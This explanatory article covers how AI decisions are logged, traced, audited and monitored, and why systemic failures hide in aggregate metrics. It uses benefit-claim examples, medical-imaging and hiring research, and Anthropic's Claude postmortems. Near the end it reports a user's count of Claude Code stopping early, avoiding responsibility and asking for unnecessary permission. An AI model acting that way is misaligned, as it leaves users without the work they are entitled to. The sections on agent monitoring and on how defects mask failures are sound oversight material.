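# Logging and tracing AI decisions at scale: why systemic failures go unseen and how they can be found

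## What is recorded when an AI system makes a decision?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide matters that affect people, such as whether a claimant receives a benefit, whether a bank lends or which job applicants get an interview. Some systems make the decision themselves, while others produce a score or recommendation that an official relies on. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) counts both as automated decisions. For example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a machine-learning model, a program that has learned patterns from past cases, on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, a National Audit Office (NAO) publication, reports that the department found the model about three times as effective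 at identifying fraud risk as a randomly chosen comparison group. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text, have widened the range of automated decision-making. They answer customers' questions as chatbots and carry out multi-step tasks as agents by operating other software.

When an AI system makes decisions at scale, nobody reads them all. Operators watch totals and averages, which can stay the same while the system treats thousands of people wrongly. Finding such a failure depends on what the system records about each decision and which decisions people check.

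In a hypothetical example, a benefits system decides 1,000,000 claims a month and normally gets 2% of them, or 20,000, wrong. A team of officials picks 1,000 decisions a month at random and compares each with the claimant's real circumstances. The operator therefore sees only about 20 of the wrong decisions and infers the rest.

Real agencies check about as many claims as the invented officials, who check 12,000 a year. For DWP's latest yearly estimates, specially trained staff reviewed a random sample of 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of those in payment for the benefits concerned (*Background Information and Methodology Note*, 2026). The invented 2% is lower than the real figure for Universal Credit. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) reports that 24 in 100 Universal Credit claims had a wrong payment, a count that includes fraud and claimants' own mistakes as well as the department's.

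### One claim, step by step

A woman who works part time and rents a flat for £180 a week uses an online form to apply to the invented system for help with her housing costs. A model turns her answers into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that she meets the conditions. Under a fixed rule, the system pays claims that score 0.70 or higher and refuses the rest. She receives the result by letter. Nobody learns whether the result was right unless she appeals or an official happens to check her claim.

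Her claim goes wrong at the first step, because the newest version of the form, version 7, collects weekly rent and the model needs a monthly figure. The model receives 180 instead of 780, so her rent looks low enough for her wages to cover. Her claim scores 0.62 instead of 0.81, and the system refuses her. In the same month, 999 other renters lose their benefit in the same way, and these 1,000 cases are among the month's 20,000 wrong decisions.

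| Step | Record for her claim | Aggregate metric to which it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Input arrives | 3 March, 09:14:07; claim 481207; form version 7; rent 180 | Claims received per day |
| Model scores the claim | 3 March, 09:14:08; claim 481207; model version 12; score 0.62 | Average score |
| Rule gives a decision | 3 March, 09:14:08; claim 481207; rule version 4; threshold 0.70; refuse | Share of claims refused |
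| Claimant learns the result | 4 March, 06:00:00; claim 481207; refusal letter sent | Letters sent per day |
| Outcome becomes known | 19 June; claim 481207; appeal succeeds (for most claims, no record at all) | Share of appeals that succeed |

The *log* is the stored record of what the system did, with one entry per event, as shown in the middle column of the table. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a guide to a widely used set of tools for collecting data about running software, describes a log as a timestamped message that need not belong to any particular user's request. On its own, the second entry in the table shows that the model produced a score of 0.62 at 09:14:08 but not which claim it scored, and among a million claims, many will have that score.

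The claim number links the separate records into a *trace*, which covers all the steps that led to one decision or completed task. In OpenTelemetry, a trace consists of spans, each of which covers one operation. The first span covers the whole request, and the others nest beneath it. Her trace is the entire middle column, read from top to bottom. Software traces usually cover the seconds in which a request passes from one program to the next. To trace a benefit decision to its outcome, the operator must also link a letter sent the next day and an appeal three months later, which may be in another office's files. *Decision Provenance* (2018) uses its title phrase for this longer chain, from a decision's inputs to its later effects, and includes the choices people made when they designed the system, such as the approval of version 7 of the form, which also helped cause the decision.

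The rule behind a decision should be recorded with particular care. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often record which rule applied, on whose authority, to which material and with what limits. Brandes is writing about decisions that call for judgement, but the gap also matters when the rule is mechanical. An investigator who had only a score of 0.62 and a refusal letter could not tell whether the threshold that morning was 0.70 or 0.65, or whether an official had overruled the system.

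An *aggregate metric* is one number computed over many decisions, such as the 2% error rate. It keeps none of the detail of the individual claims. DWP's headline overpayment rate for the year was 3.2% of benefit spending, but the rate was 8.5% for Universal Credit and 0.2% for State Pension. A *subgroup* is a set of cases that share features, such as the benefit claimed, region, language, software version or hardware. In the invented system, the claims submitted through version 7 of the form are a subgroup.

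None of the first four records shows that the refusal was wrong. Showing that requires *ground truth*, the correct answer for a case, established independently of the system. Here it comes from her tenancy agreement, which gives the rent and the period it covers. Ground truth is slow to obtain. DWP's analysts receive the final data from its reviews four to five months after the last round of interviews begins, because staff must interview claimants and gather follow-up evidence. By the time ground truth is available, the operator may have deleted the log, which it keeps only for a set *retention period*. With a retention period of 90 days, the operator deletes the record of her rent on 1 June, before her appeal succeeds on 19 June.

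### Chatbots and agents

A benefits model leaves a few short records per decision, while language models leave far more. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, use "log" for any record that arises from using an AI system: the instructions and messages it receives, its replies and any written-out reasoning, the commands it sends to other software and what comes back, and details such as times and error codes. A *transcript* is the full text log of one run of a language model or agent, including its commands to other software, which engineers call tool calls. If an agent collected the evidence for a housing claim, its transcript would contain its instructions, its search of a tenancy register, the results and the summary it wrote for the official.

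For agents, a trace covers more. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) includes in a trace the relevant state of the world at each decision point, the options the agent considered and took, with justifications, and the results it observed. How much of this is enough is an open question. The paper acknowledges that the agent giving the account and whoever demands it may disagree about what was relevant, and that events outside the agent's control may change the relevant state of the world.

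People cannot read thousands of transcripts, so operators increasingly use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads logs and classifies or scores their contents. It might read every transcript of the evidence-gathering agent and flag any where the rent in the summary differs from the rent in the register.

### Monitoring, auditing and tracing

*Monitoring* here means watching figures continuously, though some writers use the word more widely. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies it to any type of measurement after release. The operator of the benefits system might display the share of claims refused each day and set an alarm to sound if it leaves its usual range. Monitoring is quick and cheap because it needs no ground truth, but without ground truth it cannot show whether a refusal was wrong. Refusing the 1,000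 renters raises the month's share of refusals by a tenth of a percentage point.

*Auditing* means checking selected decisions against ground truth, as the officials do when they pick 1,000 claims and ask for tenancy agreements and payslips. Auditors can also make mistakes, so some programmes check their work. For SNAP, the American food benefit, state agencies review a sample of their own decisions, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) then reviews part of that sample to validate the results.

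*Tracing* means reconstructing one decision and its cause. An investigator works back from the refusal letter to the score of 0.62, then to the rent of 180, and finally to the form. This can take an afternoon if the records are complete, but it begins only when somebody suspects that decision.

How auditors choose cases determines what their results can show. DWP warns against comparing its random reviews with its fraud investigations, which start from referrals, intelligence or signs of risk and so cover only selected cases. Its targeted programme for correcting existing Universal Credit claims is far larger than the random one and had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, according to the NAO. Targeted reviews recover more money per case, but only the 13,043 randomly chosen cases give an unbiased estimate of how much error remains in claims nobody suspected.

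### Keeping some records, checking some decisions

"Sampling" can refer to two practices. *Log sampling* means keeping only some records to save storage. For example, the operator might store full traces for one claim in ten and discard the rest. *Audit sampling* means choosing some recorded decisions to check against ground truth, as the officials do with their 1,000. The term comes from accounting. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, defines it as applying an audit procedure to fewer than all the items in a class to evaluate some characteristic of the class.

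Officials can return next year to a decision that an audit sample skipped, provided its log still exists, but not to one whose log the operator never kept. Audit sampling also misses everything that log sampling left out. PCAOB points out that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and must instead sample from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents for sales that never reached the books. If the benefits system lost some claims before it gave them a number, officials could not find them by auditing its log and would have to start from claimants' own receipts.

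Even with a complete log, auditing a sample carries sampling risk, the possibility that the sample differs from the whole by chance. If the true error rate is 2%, a random sample of 1,000 claims will contain between 12 and 29 wrong decisions in roughly 95 months out of 100. A specific failure is harder to detect. The *base rate* is the share of all decisions that have that failure, here 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%. The *detection probability* is the chance that a given audit includes at least one failed decision. For the renters and a random audit of 1,000, it is about 63%. If the audit does include one, the officials see a single wrong refusal among about twenty other errors, and nothing shows them that it is one of 1,000 such refusals.

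### One cause or many

A *systemic failure* consists of many wrong decisions with one shared cause. The renters' refusals are an example. Engineers have a close relative of the term: the international electrotechnical vocabulary, in Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), defines a failure that follows deterministically from a certain cause, and that only a change to the design, the procedures, the documentation or the like can eliminate. (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use "systemic failure" in another sense, for a person whom every decision-maker fails, such as an applicant whom all employers reject.)

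Suppose the same 1,000 wrong refusals had come from scattered errors instead, such as a misread payslip in one claim and a mistyped date of birth in another. The error rate would be the same, but scattered errors fall on different people each month, and someone who applies again will probably get the right answer. A renter who applies again through version 7 of the form gets the same refusal. Scattered errors are also harder to correct, because officials must find the 1,000 claims one by one and work out what happened in each. For the renters, one engineer can correct the form, select every claim with "form version 7" in its log, convert the rents and run the decisions again. But if the operator had kept only one trace in ten, that search would find about 100 of the 1,000 people.

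The British State Pension has a failure of this kind. From 1978 to 2010, a scheme called Home Responsibilities Protection reduced the number of qualifying years that people with caring duties at home needed for a full basic pension. Some of these people's National Insurance records lack the years they should have under the scheme, so their pensions are too low. DWP estimates that it underpays State Pension by 0.3% of spending, or £390 million a year. Gaps and discrepancies in National Insurance records are the largest cause, and missing caring years account for about 60% of the underpayment from that cause. DWP and the tax authority, HMRC, have set up an exercise to correct the records. They cannot find everyone affected with a single search because the records lack the information that would identify them, so the departments have to work out who might be affected and invite them to apply.

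## How can the overall error rate look normal while one group of decisions fails?

An overall error rate is a weighted average. Each subgroup's error rate counts in proportion to the subgroup's share of all decisions:

overall error rate = sum over all subgroups of (share of decisions × error rate)

The overall error rate is an average weighted by group size, so a small group has little effect on it, however often the system gets that group's decisions wrong. A change in other groups can cancel that effect.

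### A small group in a large total

Suppose an update to the benefits system makes it misread the payslips of people who are paid every four weeks. They submit 5,000 of the month's 1,000,000 claims, and the error rate on their claims jumps from 2% to 60%. Everyone else's stays at 2%. The overall rate becomes (0.995 × 2%) + (0.005 × 60%) = 2.29%, up from 2.00%. The update has caused 2,900 more wrong decisions.

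The operator does not see the 2.29%, because officials check only 1,000 claims. They should now expect about 23 errors in their sample instead of 20. But the count varies by chance from month to month, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so a rise of three looks normal. Only about five of the 1,000 claims come from people paid every four weeks, too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

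Even if the system got all 5,000 of these claims wrong, the overall error rate would be only 2.49%. The rate might not rise at all. If the system got 3,000 of them wrong, but the same update corrected a common mistake and cut the error rate on the other 995,000 claims from 2.00% to 1.71%, the overall rate would stay at 2.00%.

If the operator knew the correct decision for all million claims, chance would move the monthly error count by only about 140, so 2,900 extra errors would be obvious. The operator would know that something had gone wrong, but could not tell from the total which claimants were affected.

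### A change in the mix of cases

The shares in the formula can change, and so can the error rates. Suppose the benefits office also runs a chatbot. Most questions it receives are easy, such as when a payment will arrive, and the rest are hard, such as how to report irregular earnings.

| Questions | Share before | Accuracy before | Share after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
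| Hard | 20% | 80% | 10% | 65% |
| All | 100% | 94.4% | 100% | 94.7% |

Overall accuracy has risen slightly, but more than one in three hard questions now gets a wrong answer, up from one in five. The operator can separate the change in accuracy from the change in the mix of questions by applying the new accuracies to the old mix. This gives an overall accuracy of 91.4%, a fall of three percentage points.

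In the extreme case, every subgroup moves one way and the total moves the other, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If accuracy on easy questions had also fallen, from 98% to 97.8%, the chatbot would have become worse at both kinds of question, but its overall accuracy would still have risen, to 94.5%. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives a well-known example. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Yet all but two of the departments in the paper's example accepted women at a higher rate than men. The overall gap arose because men and women applied to different departments, some of which were harder to get into.

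Pooling can also hide a change without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. Bias about other attributes did not appear to increase when the researchers pooled all test questions, but separating the questions by context showed that bias about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability had worsened in ambiguous contexts.

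The separate figures can also be incomplete. Which figures to trust depends on why the mix changed, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* analyses the paradox with models of cause and effect. If fewer people with irregular earnings needed help this month, the separate accuracies describe the chatbot fairly. But if those people stopped asking because its answers were bad, the failure itself changed the mix.

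### Failures per request and failures per person

An error rate also depends on what the operator counts. Suppose 20,000 people each send the chatbot 50 requests in a month, and 1% of the million requests return no answer. If these 10,000 failures occur at random, each person has a 0.99^50, or about 60%, chance of avoiding them all. The other 40%, nearly 8,000 people, experience at least one failure, and most of them experience exactly one.

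The same 10,000 failures could all happen to 200 people for whom the chatbot never works, perhaps because they have an old version of the app. The failure rate per request would still be 1%, but instead of many people having to ask a question twice, 1% of users would have no service.

People who get no service tend to stop trying, which makes the overall error rate even more misleading. If each of the 200 affected people gives up after five attempts, the log shows 1,000 failures in 991,000 requests, or 0.1%. The error rate has fallen tenfold, although nobody is better off. To distinguish this from a real improvement, the operator must count failures per person, which requires a log that links each request to its sender.

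### Subgroups nobody labelled

Separate error rates for each subgroup would expose many of these failures, provided somebody has thought of the right subgroup and the log shows which cases belong to it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases. For example, a single label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and a model may be much worse at detecting some of them than others.

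Their most worrying example was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They had a radiologist review the mistakes of an existing model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then marked every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not, so the researchers could score the model on each group separately.

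AUC is the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, who needed it most because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

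The team found a milder version in a hip-fracture model, which detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Those 38 made up 6% of the fractures but about a third of the misses (roughly 4 of 12). In a third collection, of bone and joint X-rays, the labels used as ground truth marked as abnormal only 60% of the cases in which a radiologist found degenerative joint disease. An auditor who relied on such labels would count some of the model's misses as correct answers.

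Finding the failing group remains an open problem. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard approach in medicine is still to compare results across recorded categories, which cannot reveal failures whose cause clinical logs do not record, such as a subtle difference in how a machine took the image. Some newer methods search for failing subgroups automatically by grouping cases that look alike in the model's internal representation. But developers train models to ignore irrelevant variation, so the feature that defines the failing group may be missing from that representation. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that train a model to do better on its worst group, because they usually assume the groups are already known. Its own method, CAPRA, tries to expose subgroups when the records needed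 to define them are incomplete or absent.

If the log did not record the form version, the renters whose weekly rent the benefits system treated as monthly would be a hidden subgroup of this kind. Officials could compare error rates by region, age and type of benefit and find nothing unusual.

### The same people failed by every system

Some failures do not appear in any one organisation's figures, however finely it divides them. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that consider the same ten excellent candidates and each wrongly reject two. Each company's error rate is 20%, whichever two it rejects. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no job offers. If no candidate is rejected by more than one company, everyone gets at least two offers.

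Bommasani and colleagues named this effect outcome homogenisation. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three companies each wrongly rejected 20% of candidates independently, all three would reject 0.8% of candidates (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). When the companies all reject the same two people out of ten, the actual share is 20%, so the measure is 25.

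In their experiments, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different examples from the same source, although the error rates were nearly identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a comparison of error rates by race would have missed much of it. Sharing a large pre-trained model did not have a consistent effect, and in the image tests, models trained from scratch had the most homogeneous failures.

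Toups and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial products, using an audit of services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon between 2020 and 2022. In one test of spoken-digit recognition, the three services had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If they had failed independently, all three would have misunderstood about 2.7% of the recordings, but all three misunderstood 12.9%. When a service improved, cases that both of its competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct.

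Large language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

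Consulting several models therefore protects less than it seems to. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors also distort the measured error rate when an LLM judge grades the answers. Kim and colleagues found that a judge scored weaker models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

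Researchers disagree about how much of this agreement is excessive. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same kind of data and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But their method infers difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When they included only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, they found almost no correlation because the models' shared failures made the questions look hard. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that one cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

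Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty because what is hard for a model may be easy for a person, and they had no trouble labelling the faces that all three commercial services misread. A person whom every system fails gets the same result whatever the explanation. But the explanation matters to an organisation deciding whether to buy a second model, because another model will not help if the case is hard for all of them.

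In hiring, models that share the same judgements might shut some applicants out of every firm. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten openly available models on invented applicants for 76 occupations, before and after the additional training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The training made the models better at matching skills to jobs, but it raised the share of applicants whom all ten rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. That share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because the trained models were less likely to choose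 older applicants.

### One defect hidden behind another

A decision that is wrong for two reasons still counts as one error. Suppose the 1,000 renters' claims were also missing their National Insurance numbers, and the system refused every claim without one. If engineers restored the numbers, the next month's error count would stay the same instead of falling by the 1,000 they expected, because the misread rents would still cause the refusals.

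Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, found a similar effect when they tested a way of monitoring AI agents. They gave an agent invented company accounts to audit, in sets of ten documents such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. In 100 of its 220 runs, the documents contained one planted error, such as a total that did not match across documents. The other 120 runs contained none. The agent had two known defects. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received nothing to compare, so it approved everything.

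Automatic checks on the agent's logs raised 10,453 warnings. The researchers had expected the warnings to differ between the runs with planted errors and the clean ones, but the pattern was the same in both. The invoice defect caused one check to produce about 46 warnings in every run. Anyone watching the number of warnings would have seen a steady figure that gave no information about the accounts.

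This is a small test of one deliberately immature system, and four of the paper's five authors work for Reins AI, a vendor in this field. The result also follows almost directly from the design, since an agent that never compares two documents cannot detect a discrepancy between them. Boston and colleagues expect a defect to mask errors completely only if it affects every input in the same way. A defect that affected only long documents would leave errors visible in the short ones. A fault in their testing software also obscured other findings. The software counted hidden files as missing documents, which produced 220 of the 243 warnings rated critical.

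### If total harm is what matters

One could still defend the overall rate as the right measure. If every wrong decision does the same harm, total harm depends only on the number of errors, and it does not matter whether 2,900 extra errors fall on people paid every four weeks or on claimants at random. An agency that spent its whole budget looking for small failing groups might well do less good than one that worked on the 20,000 ordinary errors made each month.

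The reply depends on errors being equally harmful, and often they are not. Missing an untreated collapsed lung is worse than missing one that already has a drain. Errors also do more harm when they fall repeatedly on the same person. A tenant who wrongly loses her housing benefit for twelve months may be evicted, while twelve tenants who each lose one month's payment may all keep their homes. An operator could give worse errors more weight in the average, but would first need to know who suffered which errors, which the overall rate does not show.

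Checking error rates by group would be worthwhile even if all errors were equally bad and the only goal were to reduce the total. One correction to how the system reads payslips would prevent 2,900 wrong decisions a month, and few other repairs would prevent as many for the same effort.

The defence is stronger where the number of places is fixed. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) note that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Sharing one changes which ten are left out, but they think it is unclear whether it makes any particular social group more likely to be excluded. Kim and colleagues' simulations partly support this view. When each firm had one job to fill, applicants who found work got jobs they preferred more, on average, if all the firms used the same model. Their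 figure of 20% for applicants without an interview is therefore not a forecast of unemployment.

Unlike a job, a benefit that the system wrongly refuses a renter does not go to another claimant, so the refusal adds to the total harm. Hedden and Raghavan do see one practical advantage in a shared algorithm that also applies to benefits: discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when all the outcomes depend on one algorithm than when they result from many interacting ones.

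## How did faults in widely used AI services go unexplained for weeks?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published postmortems (engineers' reports on what went wrong) for periods when their language models gave worse answers than intended. Anthropic took about six weeks to explain a set of faults that began in August 2025, and about seven weeks to explain another set that began in March 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty update within five days, but had released it despite doubts among its own testers.

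### Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic offers its Claude models on its own platform and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), its engineers introduced three separate bugs in August 2025.

The longest-lasting fault was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. From 5 August, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to the load balancing, the rules that spread requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

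The misrouting rate depended on where customers bought the service. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected fewer than 4 requests in a million on Google's Vertex AI. A company that used Claude through Google could have tested it carefully and found nothing wrong.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. As with the benefits office's chatbot, a small share of requests failed, but this affected many users because each sent so many requests. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a message, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. Some people's conversations therefore went badly from then on, while others who made similar requests had no trouble.

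Two more bugs followed in late August, both on servers with Google's TPU chips. One made the models occasionally output wrong tokens, which could put Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The other arose when engineers rewrote the step that picks each next token from the most probable candidates. The new code exposed a fault in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault, and the engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once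 and fail the next time, and the fault's behavior changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. The engineers confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but never reproduced it in Sonnet 4.

#### Why the evaluations missed it

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial release to a small group. None of these detected the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, it may write a faulty line of code, see the error message, correct the line and still pass the test.

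Averaging also hides a fault of this size. If the wrong servers had cut the share of tasks completed from 80% to 60%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the average by 0.16 percentage points. Even the worst hour would have lowered it by only 3.2 points, and Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations were noisy. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server cannot detect a routing error, and Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

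Users' complaints were hard to interpret too. In early August they looked like normal variation in feedback, and by the end of the month they described different symptoms. Anthropic began investigating in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic restricts how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. If someone described a bad answer on Reddit but did not report it through the product, engineers might not have been able to read the conversation they needed to reproduce the problem.

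Anthropic could have found the misrouting without reading anyone's conversations. A record of each request's length and the type of server that answered it would have let the company count short requests on long-context servers from the first day. It probably had such records, since it later reported the share of requests misrouted on each platform. But it says it lacked a clear way to connect the complaints with its recent changes. A dated list of changes, together with the server type behind each complaint, would have pointed to the routing much sooner.

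#### What Anthropic told its users

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August programmers were widely sharing examples of poor answers, and that some suspected Anthropic of limiting the service or quietly changing its models. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an early notice from Anthropic acknowledging a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4.1. He thought the admission notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. The notice's dates, 25 to 28 August, match those in the postmortem for the stray characters in Opus 4.1, but that bug remained in Sonnet 4 for several more days.

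On 9 September, Anthropic said in a status entry titled *Model output quality* (2025) that a bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and that it had resolved the incident. In its postmortem eight days later, Anthropic said that the bug had affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour and that the routing fix had not reached all of its own platform until 16 September.

*Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) is a customer's complaint about paying $200 a month through weeks of silence. The customer asked for routing percentages, exact rollout times, refunds and a public dashboard of quality scores. Anthropic's postmortem gave percentages and dates but no refunds or dashboard. The customer also suspected that Anthropic had deliberately lowered quality to cope with demand. Anthropic denies this, and outsiders cannot check the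 denial without its internal records.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Claude Code reads and edits files on a programmer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model, using instructions and settings that Anthropic chooses. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in the quality of Claude Code's work to three changes in this software around the model. Customers whose own programs called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

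| Change | In force | Who felt it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Older reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

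A user who had manually chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing before 16 April, while one who kept the default and left sessions idle for long periods would have had two problems at once in early April.

Anthropic lowered Claude's default reasoning effort on purpose, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Internal tests suggested that medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. The company announced the change in a dialog box, and most users kept the new default. After users complained, Anthropic reversed the change, which it now calls the wrong trade-off.

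#### The caching bug, step by step

A programmer might spend a morning on a difficult bug with Claude Code, then resume after a two-hour break. With each new message, Claude Code normally sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning, which shows why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of this material, called a cache, so they don't have to process it all again.

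After a period without activity, the servers discard the copy, so they must process the whole conversation again when the user sends the next message. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports comments by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, that in an extreme case this could mean processing 900,000 tokens and using a large part of the user's allowance. Anthropic decided to shorten the conversation at this point by deleting the older reasoning once, then resume sending the full history.

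The bug made the program keep deleting Claude's earlier reasoning for the rest of the session, so each request kept only the most recent block. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Claude continued editing files without any record of why it had started, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The deletions also stopped requests from matching the cached copy, so the servers had to reprocess more text. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage allowances were running out too quickly.

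The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It caused problems only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Many staff used a different version of the program from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

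Cache records could have shortened the search. The cache should normally work again soon after an idle session resumes, but with this bug the misses continued. If Anthropic had compared cache misses in sessions with and without an idle break, it would probably have seen the difference soon after 26 March, without having to judge the quality of Claude's code.

#### A drop of 3%

The instruction of 16 April limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and seen no decline in its usual evaluations. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

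Anthropic does not state how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks each contained. The more evaluations a team runs, the more likely it is that the score on one will fall by chance, although chance is a less convincing explanation when the scores of two models fall similarly.

Outsiders' measurements of Claude's work disagreed widely that spring. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*. But on 6 April, when the lower effort and the caching bug were both in effect, a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Issue* pointed to an independent tracker that showed no problem.

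Such trackers run few tasks. One tracker's creator wrote on Hacker News that running 50 programming tasks a day would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, and that the daily results were too uncertain to be very useful. If a model passes half of 50 tasks, its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, so one day's result can't reveal a 3% drop. A tracker that runs each task without a long break would also never trigger the caching bug.

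#### What users' own logs showed

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Her main finding was that Claude had gone from reading several files before making a change to editing almost at once (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Laurenzo also counted the times Claude stopped early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. These rose from zero in early March to about ten a day, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*.

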